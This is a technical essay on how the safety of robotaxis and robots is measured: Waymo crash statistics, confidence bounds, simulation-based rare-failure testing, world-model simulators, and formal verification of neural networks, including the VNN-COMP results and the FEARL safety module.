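There are two ways to make the units match, and they give quite different results for the same two crashes. One is to count how often a human driver's car is in a fatal crash, which The Argument puts at once per 56 million miles. By this measure, Waymo looks slightly better than human drivers. The other, which Koopman favours, is to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. Waymo's share is a seventh of one death and a third of the other, or 0.47 deaths. That makes its rate one death per 270 million miles, less than a third of the average.

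None of the three means much with so few events. At the human rate of one fatal crash per 56 million miles, the expected number over that distance is 2.3. The two observed are compatible with a true rate between about a tenth of the human rate and three times it. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. At the early 2026 pace of about 17 million miles a month, that is more than eight years away, though the fleet is growing fast. When Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week, he thought that even matching the average driver would take perhaps 20 years without a death (*Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*).

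The Argument makes a better point when it says we should not wait for data on deaths, because injuries are so much more common. If a car rarely hits anyone hard enough to hurt them, it should rarely kill anyone either. This seems right for the streets in the data, and a city deciding whether to admit Waymo has good statistical grounds to expect fewer serious injuries. But the ratio of deaths to injuries could change at motorway speeds, or if fewer passengers wear seat belts because they wrongly assume they don't need them, as Liu suspects.

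### What a good average leaves open

A failure rate estimated from past miles applies to the φ and π in the residual risk formula as they were when those miles were driven. Both change, so past miles do not establish that a controller will be safe in the future.

A software update changes φ. Koopman says companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update because nobody knows whether the new version will be worse. Waymo replies that pooling versions is normal in vehicle safety research, that splitting the data weakens the statistics, and that it tests each release separately before use. Both have a point, and how much a reset would weaken the evidence depends on the outcome being measured. Over the distance Waymo covers in a month at its early 2026 pace, human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes and Waymo about 11. That is enough to show a reduction of at least two thirds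 for a single version. But the 300 million miles needed to assess deaths would take about a year and a half, and few versions are likely to last that long unchanged.

The remote staff who advise the cars are also part of φ. In Zipper's article, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that a safety record means little without information about this human help. An outside auditor found that Waymo's remote assistance follows industry practice. But if each employee later looked after more cars, the miles already driven would be weaker evidence.

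New places change π. Waymo's statistics cover five of the 15 cities where it operates, none of which gets much snow, and they exclude freeways. Conditions can matter even within a city. Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes* reports a matched study in which automated cars generally had fewer accidents than human drivers but 5.25 times as many at dawn and dusk. That result may not apply to Waymo's current cars, but it shows how automated cars can have fewer accidents overall and far more in some conditions.

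An average can also hide a dangerous behaviour. Waymo had to recall its software in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. If such a behaviour injured one child every 50 million miles, it would add about five crashes to the 182 on record and lower the headline reduction by half a percentage point. The small effect on the average wouldn't excuse the behaviour to the federal regulator, which, Koopman and Widen note, looks for specific behaviours linked to a pattern of harm and has not historically weighed a vehicle's net risk. Koopman expects the public to do the same, comparing robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, though a strict utilitarian would not.

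Crash totals can omit harm that a vehicle contributes to without touching anything. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that a routing error sent onto a freeway it was not qualified to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The company's comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. The rule is reasonable, since police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that weren't in contact with anything, but it favours a car whose typical mistake is to stop in the wrong place.

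Waymo's typical mistake does appear to be stopping where it shouldn't or staying there too long. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved an injury or airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Most of these were plainly the other driver's fault, but where the Waymo may have contributed, it had nearly always made this mistake. Waymo's own figures show a similar pattern, with injury crashes between vehicles at intersections falling by 96% but front-to-rear ones by only 48%.

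Other robotaxi companies provide much less data to analyse. They must report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Tesla removes descriptions of what happened from its federal crash reports, according to Understanding AI.

### Robot arms and humanoids

The evidence for vision-language-action models (VLAs) is even weaker. Laboratories commonly give a robot 10 to 50 attempts at each task and report the success rate. If a robot succeeds in ten out of ten attempts, its failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If one model succeeds 45 times out of 50 and another 40 times, the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are 78–97% and 66–90%, so the data do not establish which is better.

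These calculations also assume that the trials are independent samples of the scenarios the robot will meet. Fifty attempts in one laboratory kitchen, with a researcher putting the same mug back each time, are a reasonable sample of that kitchen but closer to a single trial if the claim is about kitchens in general. To support a claim about homes, researchers would have to sample homes at random, along with the objects, lighting and people in them, and few laboratories could afford to test in many homes.

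A robot's success rate also doesn't measure its safety. Dropping a sponge is a failure that hurts no one, and delivering a mug may count as a success even if the robot's elbow brushed a child's face on the way. Estimating the risk of injury requires a separate count of dangerous events, a record of every time a person stepped in, and a rule fixed beforehand for which attempts count. If the researchers can discard an attempt because "the robot wasn't set up properly", 50 successes out of 50 prove even less than the formula suggests.

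Some robots could meet the statistical requirement quite easily. He et al. cite a threshold of 10⁻⁴ failures per item for large-scale use of manipulation robots. By the rule of three, that takes 30,000 items without a failure, which a warehouse arm handling one a minute could complete in three weeks of running continuously. The software would have to stay unchanged during that time, and the items would have to resemble later ones. Humanoids in homes have no such unit of work. The number shipped, which is the figure reported in the news, is no substitute for the number of hours they have operated unsupervised near people.

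### Provable probabilistic safety

He and colleagues want stronger guarantees than counting can give, without having to prove that a machine never fails. As far as they know, nobody has established that a car can drive in real traffic without ever crashing. They argue for *provable probabilistic safety*, in which a developer proves that the residual risk is below a threshold, improves the machine, and then proves that the risk is below a lower threshold.

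The proof starts by splitting the scenarios in two. For a set Ω that is simple enough, mathematical methods establish that the machine never fails. For everything outside Ω, the developer samples n scenarios in a simulator and counts failures. The residual risk is below θ if

observed failure rate + Δ_E + Δ_φ + Δ_π < θ.

Δ_E is the sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. After a run with no failures, it is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and the paper's confidence formula, 1 − (1 − ε)^N for N samples and a failure rate of ε, is another form of it. Δ_φ is the error from differences in behavior between the simulated and real machines, and Δ_π is the error from differences between the simulated and real surroundings. Sampling that concentrates on dangerous scenarios can reduce the number of simulations needed.

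The inequality is sound because it adds every way in which the simulated failure rate could be too low. But Δ_π depends on the true distribution of future scenarios, which nobody knows. Suppose θ is one failure per 100,000 trips and the car completes ten million simulated trips without a failure, so the sampling error is tiny. If the simulator contains no citywide power cuts, but in reality one trip in 20,000 meets one and the car fails on half of those trips, the true failure rate is one in 40,000. Running more trips in that simulator would not reveal this. Waymo's cars met such a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, and many stopped and blocked major junctions.

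The paper acknowledges that this gap is hard to quantify. It suggests using samples from reality and the simulator to estimate how much more often each kind of scenario occurs in reality. That can correct the frequency of scenarios somebody has recorded. The rule of three applies again to the rest, so a kind of scenario that is absent from n recorded trips could still occur at a rate of 3/n. To rule out unknown dangers at the level of one trip in a million, a developer would need recordings of about three million real trips, chosen to represent future use.

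The power cut also violated the assumption that failures are independent, because it stopped many cars at once. An apparent shutdown of Apollo Go's robotaxis across the Chinese city of Wuhan in April 2026 did the same, and several crashes seem to have followed. When one event can affect every car running the same software, a thousand cars do not provide a thousand independent trials of it. A fleet can therefore go years without a recorded failure and then have hundreds in an hour.

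People near the machine raise a different problem because they may react to it. He and colleagues treat the behaviour of surrounding traffic as nearly independent of the machine, and model the people who do react to it as adversaries, within limits. But other drivers clearly react to robotaxis. Understanding AI's review includes a case in which an SUV driver cut off a Waymo and then reversed into it twice, apparently on purpose. Assuming ordinary behaviour would leave out such cases, while assuming the worst from everyone would cover them but might push the provable risk so high that no car could pass.

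The proposal has one advantage over counting miles driven. An update changes φ, so the developer has to repeat the simulated trials and check again that the simulated machine matches the real one. But recordings of how often power cuts, fire engines and cyclists appear stay useful across versions, at least where the streets and the people on them haven't changed much.

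## Finding rare failures in simulation

Simulated driving is cheap and injures nobody, so a simulator is the obvious place to cover the distances needed to satisfy the rule of three. Waymo had simulated 15 billion miles by early 2021, according to *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021).

A simulation study has five steps. The developer first describes the possible scenarios by variables such as the speed of each car, the gaps between cars and the weather. A program then picks particular scenarios, either by drawing them at random with realistic frequencies or by searching for dangerous ones. The controller runs through each scenario in a closed loop, with the simulator computing what the sensors would register after every action. A person or a program judges whether the run was safe. Finally,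 if the scenarios are a random sample, the share of failures estimates the failure rate:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from P.

As in the residual risk formula, f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, but P is now how often each scenario occurs in the simulator. Feng and colleagues built their simulated traffic from the University of Michigan's recordings of human drivers. They kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s on dry roads in daylight, so the simulation can't show how a car copes with rain or darkness. Once a second, each simulated vehicle either changes lane or applies one of 31 accelerations, with the same frequencies as human drivers in a similar position. The speeds and gaps in the simulated traffic closely matched the recordings.

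### Making dangerous events more common

Nearly all randomly sampled trips are uneventful. Estimating a failure rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 failures, so a car that fails once in a million trips would need 100 million simulated trips. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) shows that this number grows without limit as failures become rarer, so safer cars take more simulation to test.

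Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. The program draws scenarios from an altered distribution Q instead of the realistic P, and multiplies each result by a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from Q.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in 1% of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in a million. A million ordinary simulated trips would include about 100 cut-ins and one crash, which is too few for a useful estimate. If the tester makes cut-ins 100 times more frequent, so that they occur on one trip in 100, a million trips would include about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The tester then weights each crash by (1/10,000)/(1/100) = 0.01, so the 100 crashes count as one and the estimate is still one in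 a million. This estimate is more reliable because it is based on 100 crashes, and random sampling would need about 100 million trips to produce that many.

The method can badly underestimate the crash rate if the car has a second weakness that the tester doesn't know about. Suppose the car also crashes once in a million trips because it fails to recognise a mattress on the road. The true crash rate is then two in a million, but the altered simulation doesn't make mattresses more common. A million simulated trips have a 37% chance of including no mattress crash, in which case the estimate would be about half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If one mattress crash does occur, its weight is about 1, as much as all the cut-in crashes combined. As a remedy, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes choosing a Q that covers every kind of dangerous scenario,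 but this requires finding them all first.

Changing many variables at once causes a different problem. When the variables are independent, the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for each changed variable, so the weights spread out quickly. If each changed variable increases the number of runs needed by 10%, changing a hundred multiplies it by about 14,000. Feng and colleagues avoid this by having the simulated vehicles behave like human drivers except at selected moments, when one of them makes a dangerous move. A learned model selects the vehicle and the move, and the weights only have to correct for those moments. This suits road traffic because crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of fatal injuries in US crashes in 2018. In simulated highway driving, the method reached the same accuracy as random sampling "multiple orders of magnitude" faster.

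Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, write that importance sampling can still be very inefficient for complex scenarios, so many methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects. They instead train the simulated traffic only on safety-critical moments. If one moment in a million is critical, they prove under simplifying assumptions that this reduces the variance of the training signal at least a millionfold. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) points out that importance sampling might not produce an accurate estimate at all on a test track, where a developer may be limited to a few dozen runs.

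### Searching for failures

Other methods hunt for failures without trying to estimate how often they occur. In adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to autonomous vehicles in 2018, a learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the sensors. It earns a reward for causing a failure and pays a penalty for unlikely disturbances. Among all the sequences of disturbances that end in a failure, it looks for the one with the highest value of

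log p(d₁) + log p(d₂) + … + log p(d_T),

where p(dₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. This is the most likely way for the car to fail. Without the penalty, the algorithm might simply make the pedestrian sprint into the side of the car, which would tell engineers very little.

Searches can find many failures. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes AdvSim, a program that alters the paths of vehicles in recorded traffic and simulates what the lidar would then detect. AdvSim increased collisions by 376%, and retraining the controller on the altered cases eliminated some of those collisions.

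But the results of a search can't be read directly as a failure rate. Another of Dietterich's examples is a network that detects runways. A search that concentrated on the network's weak spots found failures in 57.2% of samples, about 95 times the 0.6% found by random sampling. Weighting the samples to correct for that concentration gave an estimate of 0.58%, in line with random sampling. The correction requires knowing how likely the search was to try each scenario, and many search methods can't provide that probability. A search that finds no failures doesn't justify the 3/n bound either, because its scenarios aren't a random sample of those the car will meet.

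Splitting, one of the techniques that He and colleagues suggest, produces more failures to study and still gives a valid estimate of the failure rate. It copies each simulation run that comes close to a failure and continues the copies separately, counting each as a fraction of the original run.

Newer searches use generative models. *StressDream* (2026) uses a video world model, which generates the camera images that would follow a robot's actions. It steers the video towards a failure described in words, so that developers can look for actions that stay safe even in a bad future. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) uses one model to attack a robotics model and a third to judge the answers. In one case, the attacker asked where an object was that wasn't in the scene, and the robotics model hallucinated an answer.

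### Which scenarios count as enough

Testers of ordinary software often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests execute. The closest equivalent for a neural network is neuron coverage, the share of its neurons that the tests activate. Zheng and colleagues report that neuron coverage is hard to interpret and correlates only weakly with finding defects. That isn't surprising, since a few hundred varied photographs might activate most of the neurons without showing a dangerous situation.

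They favour coverage of what happens in the scene, meaning the objects, their spatial relations, interactions and trajectories, and the surrounding conditions. This is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Suppose a developer describes scenes by 20 features with five possible values each. A test suite could include all 4,750 pairs of values and still contain almost none of the 95 trillion full combinations. The score also depends on which features are listed, so a suite could reach 100% without including a single wheelchair if nobody had listed wheelchairs.

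Language models can help with the list and can turn a written requirement into a structured scenario. According to Zheng and colleagues, they also produce invalid scenarios, with objects in unrealistic positions, conditions that could not occur or incomplete interactions. The results vary with the prompt's wording, and people often have to check them. Failure in an impossible scene may not mean that the controller is faulty, and even a thousand passes in such scenes are little evidence that it is safe.

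The group proposes generating scenarios under symbolic constraints, such as physical rules, a graph of the objects and their relations, or a formal language in which the model has to write the scene. A rule that two solid objects can't occupy the same space would catch a car inside a bus. Rules about behaviour are riskier because they can also exclude realistic scenarios. "Pedestrians do not walk on motorways" would remove many unrealistic scenes, but also the real case of a driver getting out of a broken-down car. A second model can also filter the output. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) kept a generated scene only if a critic model confirmed, among other things, that it contained a hazard and that the robot would need both the image and the instruction to recognise it.

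### Judging the runs

Nobody can watch a hundred million simulated trips, so a program has to decide which ones were safe. Collisions are easy to detect in a conventional simulator, which tracks the position of every object. Dangerous behaviour that doesn't break the program's safety rule is harder to detect. Dietterich gives the example of a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way in time, the car has kept its distance and the program records no problem. A better program would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian hadn't jumped.

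When the simulator produces only video, another AI model usually judges the outcome. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used two models to judge whether robots had completed their tasks. The models agreed on 90.1% of the videos, and an expert decided the rest. In spot checks of the videos on which the models agreed, their labels matched human judgement 97% of the time.

This is good enough for comparing robots that fail on a third of their attempts, but small errors matter far more when failures are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe runs and misses 10% of failures. In a million runs with 100 failures, it would flag about 10,000 safe runs and 90 failures. People could review the flagged runs, but nobody would look at the ten failures the judge had passed as safe. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining learned judges with symbolic rules and physical constraints,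 which should help with errors that a rule can describe.

### How well simulated results predict real ones

Conventional simulators for robot arms model cloth, liquids and contact between objects poorly, and engineers have to model each scene by hand. World models avoid this manual work because they learn from video. The robot's controller acts on the images they generate as it would on real ones.

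The usual measure of accuracy is the correlation between simulated and real success rates across several controllers, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. Many of the reported results are excellent:

- Choromanski and colleagues compared eight controllers on five tasks, using more than 1,600 real trials over the whole study. Their world model ranked the controllers correctly, though it predicted lower success rates than the real ones.
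- *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced a real-world ranking of eight controllers using 100 hours of computing on a single high-end chip.
- *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 for three controllers on four tasks.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six controllers. Its world model only replayed actions that the controllers had already chosen, so the test did not close the loop.

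The samples of real runs are often small. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used five for each task and controller. Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on which controllers the researchers choose. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar controllers may be inaccurate for one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulation.

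Zhang and colleagues got much worse results. They compared seven world models with a conventional simulator, using five controllers on 20 two-armed tasks. The best world model had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator, against 0.942 for a second run of the simulator itself. They also looked for small changes to a scene that made a controller much less reliable. World models underestimated the effect in 95.2% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a controller's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

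World models often show success where a real robot would fail, partly because most robot recordings show successes. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) tested world models on actions that should fail, such as gripping an object too weakly, and the generated videos often showed success anyway. Further training on successful demonstrations raised one model's task completion score from 14 to 92 but lowered its score for showing failures correctly from 48.7 to 23.1. The larger version of the original model scored only 12.8 on failures. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) likewise found that competing world models often overestimated real success, and that faithfulness to the robot's actions over long runs mattered more than realistic images. The paper promotes its own world model, but its finding about images fits the other evidence.

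Adding failures to the training data seems to help, and *ProWorld* adds failed attempts from a conventional simulator. *DreamTrue* (2026), which also targets invented successes, reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. *PrimeSim* (2026) has the lowest recent error, an average of 2.8 points across eight controllers. Both papers measured error against a conventional simulator, so these figures exclude any gap between that simulator and reality.

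Even 2.8 points is far too much for a safety claim, since it is 280 times the failure rate of one in 10,000 that He and colleagues cite for the large-scale use of manipulation robots. A high correlation doesn't help, because a simulator that reproduced exactly half of every controller's failures would have a correlation of 1. Developers also can't apply a standard correction, because some world models are too optimistic and others too pessimistic. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality, and argues that this doesn't matter for deciding which of two controllers is better. That is right, and world models are currently useful mainly for such comparisons.

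All these measurements concern robots handling objects, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a world model simulates traffic. Developers of driving simulators can avoid some of the errors by using a world model for only part of the simulation. OmniDreams, for example, generates the sensor images inside a simulator that computes the traffic and physics separately.

World models are also useful for finding failures, because engineers can check each predicted failure on a real robot. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into pictures of a robot's workspace and used a world model to predict what the robot would do. In the simulation, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The team then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. This kind of check can't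 reveal failures in tasks that the world model wrongly predicts will succeed, and the *MiraBench* results suggest that these failures include weak grips and dropped objects.

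## Proving properties of a neural network

When a search finds no failures, there could still be one among the inputs it never tried. Formal verification can rule this out for a stated set of inputs, because it deals with the whole set at once, even if the set is infinite. Write Φ for the network, X for the set of inputs and S for the forbidden outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the verifier's task as showing that

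Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X.

The property holds if X contains no input for which the network's output is forbidden. Any such input is a counterexample, and an engineer can run the network on it to see the failure.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A typical network consists of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply a simple nonlinear function. The most common function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Take a network with one input and two such units:

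y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

Suppose any output above 1.5 is forbidden. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each unit in turn. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x). The method therefore bounds their sum between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out a forbidden output. But an output of 2 would require x to be 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. The bound is loose because the method ignores that both units receive the same x.

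Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x is at least 0, the second unit gives 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit gives 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. Linear bound propagation passes lines like these through the network, layer by layer. Other tools use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as sets of points reachable from a centre by moving limited distances in fixed directions. Zonotopes also keep track of relationships between the units' values. In deep networks even these bounds become loose, because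 each layer adds some slack.

Most tools therefore combine bounds with splitting, a method known as branch and bound. The tool first computes bounds for the whole input set. If they exclude the forbidden outputs, it has proved the property. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by halving the range of an input or by treating one ReLU unit as positive in one half and negative in the other. Each half has tighter bounds, and the tool splits it again if they are still too loose. It stops when the bounds exclude the forbidden outputs for every piece, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out.

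### Why the cases multiply

Only undecided units, whose input could be positive or negative, need splitting. With n of them, there can be 2ⁿ cases. The example has two, which gives four cases, but only two of these matter because x and −x can't both be positive or both be negative. A network with 300 undecided units could have about 10⁹⁰ cases. A good bound can eliminate a vast number of them at once, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it will.

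There is a theoretical reason for this. In 2017, Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A method that quickly solved every case of one could be adapted to solve all the others quickly, but nobody has found such a method.

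The first half of the proof shows that a solution is easy to check. Once it is known which units are positive, the whole network is linear, and a standard method can quickly determine whether any input that produces those signs gives a forbidden output. The second half builds networks that encode logic puzzles, so that a forbidden output is reachable exactly when the puzzle has a solution. One hidden layer and one output are enough. But Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, the time needed grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem, which is a good reason to keep a network small if someone has to verify it.

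Verifying a neural network can be hard even when it has few inputs. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study the problem of deciding whether a network's output can be positive. They prove that, under a standard conjecture, the running time even for two-layer networks is a power of the network's size, and that power has to grow with the number of inputs. They also prove that approximating the largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard. These results concern the worst case, and a network trained for a practical task may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a hard problem.

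### What the tools can do

The best evidence on practical networks comes from an annual competition, reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That total includes all 1,080 problems from a single benchmark about classifying sentences. Without that benchmark, the tool's share would be 91%.

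The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks, while the 2026 results list 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Two researchers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The table shows some of the winner's results.

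| Networks | Parameters | What has to hold | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice over ranges of flight situations | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | Same label after small pixel changes | up to 480 seconds | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |
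| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | Same label if the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns very slightly | 3.5 minutes on average | 99 of 100 |
| Photograph classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. The winning tool now takes about two seconds on many of those properties. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The same tool settled every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, but only 62% for transformers with fewer than 80,000. The transformer benchmark excluded easy cases, and transformers are also harder to bound because they contain more complicated nonlinear functions than ReLU.

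Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are transformers too, but they are far too large for current methods to prove properties of a complete model. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has 5 billion parameters, about 36 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 65,000 times as many as the transformers in the table. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtains guaranteed bounds for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but only for single attention layers.

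Choosing X is also difficult, and larger computers would not change that. The image benchmarks start from particular pictures and allow tiny changes to them. A robot's camera can easily move more than a hundredth of a millimetre between frames, and a proof about one photograph of a pedestrian doesn't cover a different photograph of her. Engineers would like X to be every image that contains a pedestrian, but nobody can define that set in terms of pixels. The ACAS Xu proofs cover large and meaningful sets because the network receives just five numbers describing the state of the aircraft.

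### Wrong answers and rounding

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false, but bugs can make it unsound. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. An incorrect answer could be either a false proof or an invalid counterexample. One tool gave 955 incorrect answers, which its author blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner gave one, on a benchmark with counterexamples deliberately hidden from standard searches.

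False proofs may be more common than these counts suggest. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may all be correct, but the designers had filtered out most problems with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would score equally well. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

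Rounding is a subtler problem. Many proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers store a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. The order of additions can also change a result, and it varies among graphics processors. The network on a robot's chip is therefore slightly different from the one in the proof, and a property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may fail on the robot.

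The competition has no complete answer to this problem. Its organisers run each counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, and so does a tool that proved no counterexample exists. A developer can reduce the danger by proving that the output stays away from the forbidden set by more than any plausible rounding error. Ladner and colleagues eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. That would guard against bugs in the verifier, but the proof would still have to describe the arithmetic of the robot's chip.

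### Putting a small network after the large one

If nobody can verify a large network, one option is to let a small one choose the final action. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) does this in a system called FEARL. A large controller condenses the camera image and the instruction into a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small safety module receives this vector and readings from a few safety sensors, such as lidar distances, and chooses the action. The module has two layers of 32 units. In the version whose controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), the module has about 2,000 parameters and the VLA has about 256 million.

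A safety rule then has the form

if s is in R, the action is not in U, for every context vector z.

Here s stands for the sensor readings, R for a dangerous range of readings and U for the actions that are unsafe in that range. One rule for an indoor robot forbids driving forward if the three middle lidar rays all measure 20 centimetres or less. The rule has to hold for every z between the limits, including vectors that the controller would never produce. If the controller mistakes a wall for a doorway, the robot may try to go the wrong way, but where the rule holds it won't drive forward into the wall. The limits on z are essential because they bound the set of inputs, so that a tool can divide it up and check it.

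The team tested FEARL on three simulated tasks: a simple two-dimensional playground, indoor navigation with a wheeled robot and outdoor navigation with a four-legged one. They trained the module together with the controller or after it, then certified as much of its input space as they could. Outside the certified region, a shield checks each proposed action against the rules and replaces it if unsafe.

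| Task | Certified volume | Success, without and with shield | Violations, without and with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% and 71.3% | 1.3% and 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, VLA controller | 91.2% | 80.1% and 68.2% | 2.7% and 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% and 87.2% | 1.6% and 0% | 0.74% |

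Certification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, and happens only once, before the robot is used. Corsi and colleagues call the performance losses small, which is fair for three of the four rows. With the VLA, success fell by 12 percentage points although the shield replaced only about one action in 90. That version had a larger certified volume than the custom one but needed about nine times as many replacements, so the certified volume alone doesn't predict how much a shield will interfere.

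The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of safety than they look. The team tested each policy over 100 episodes and averaged the results over three random seeds. Even if that means 300 episodes per task, observing no violations is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 1%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The case for FEARL therefore depends mainly on the certificate.

### What "certified" guarantees

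The certificate is statistical, not a proof in the sense used so far. It comes from ε-ProVe, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. The program takes a box of inputs, samples n random points in it and runs the network on each. It certifies the box if every point obeys the rule and marks it as unsafe if every point breaks the rule. If the results are mixed, it halves the box and repeats the process on both halves, up to a set depth. Sampling underestimates the range of outputs, whereas branch and bound overestimates it and so errs on the side of caution.

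This is the rule of three applied to points in a box. Suppose more than a fraction 1 − R of a box breaks the rule. The chance that n random points all miss the bad part is then less than Rⁿ. For m certified boxes, the confidence that none of them has a larger bad part is at least

(1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ.

Corsi and colleagues used 3,500 points per box in simulation and aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume was unsafe. The chance of wrongly certifying a single box is 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 40 million. At that rate, confidence stays at 99.99% or higher for up to about 4,200 boxes. But the program could halve the space up to 20 times, which allows about a million boxes and would reduce the confidence to 97.5%.

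The guarantee is much weaker for the real robot. There the team reduced the sample to 100 points per box and reported a confidence of 97.6% with the same 0.5% limit. But the formula gives a confidence of 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%, for a single box and almost zero for ten. At 97.6% confidence, 100 safe samples only show that less than about 3.7% of one box is unsafe.

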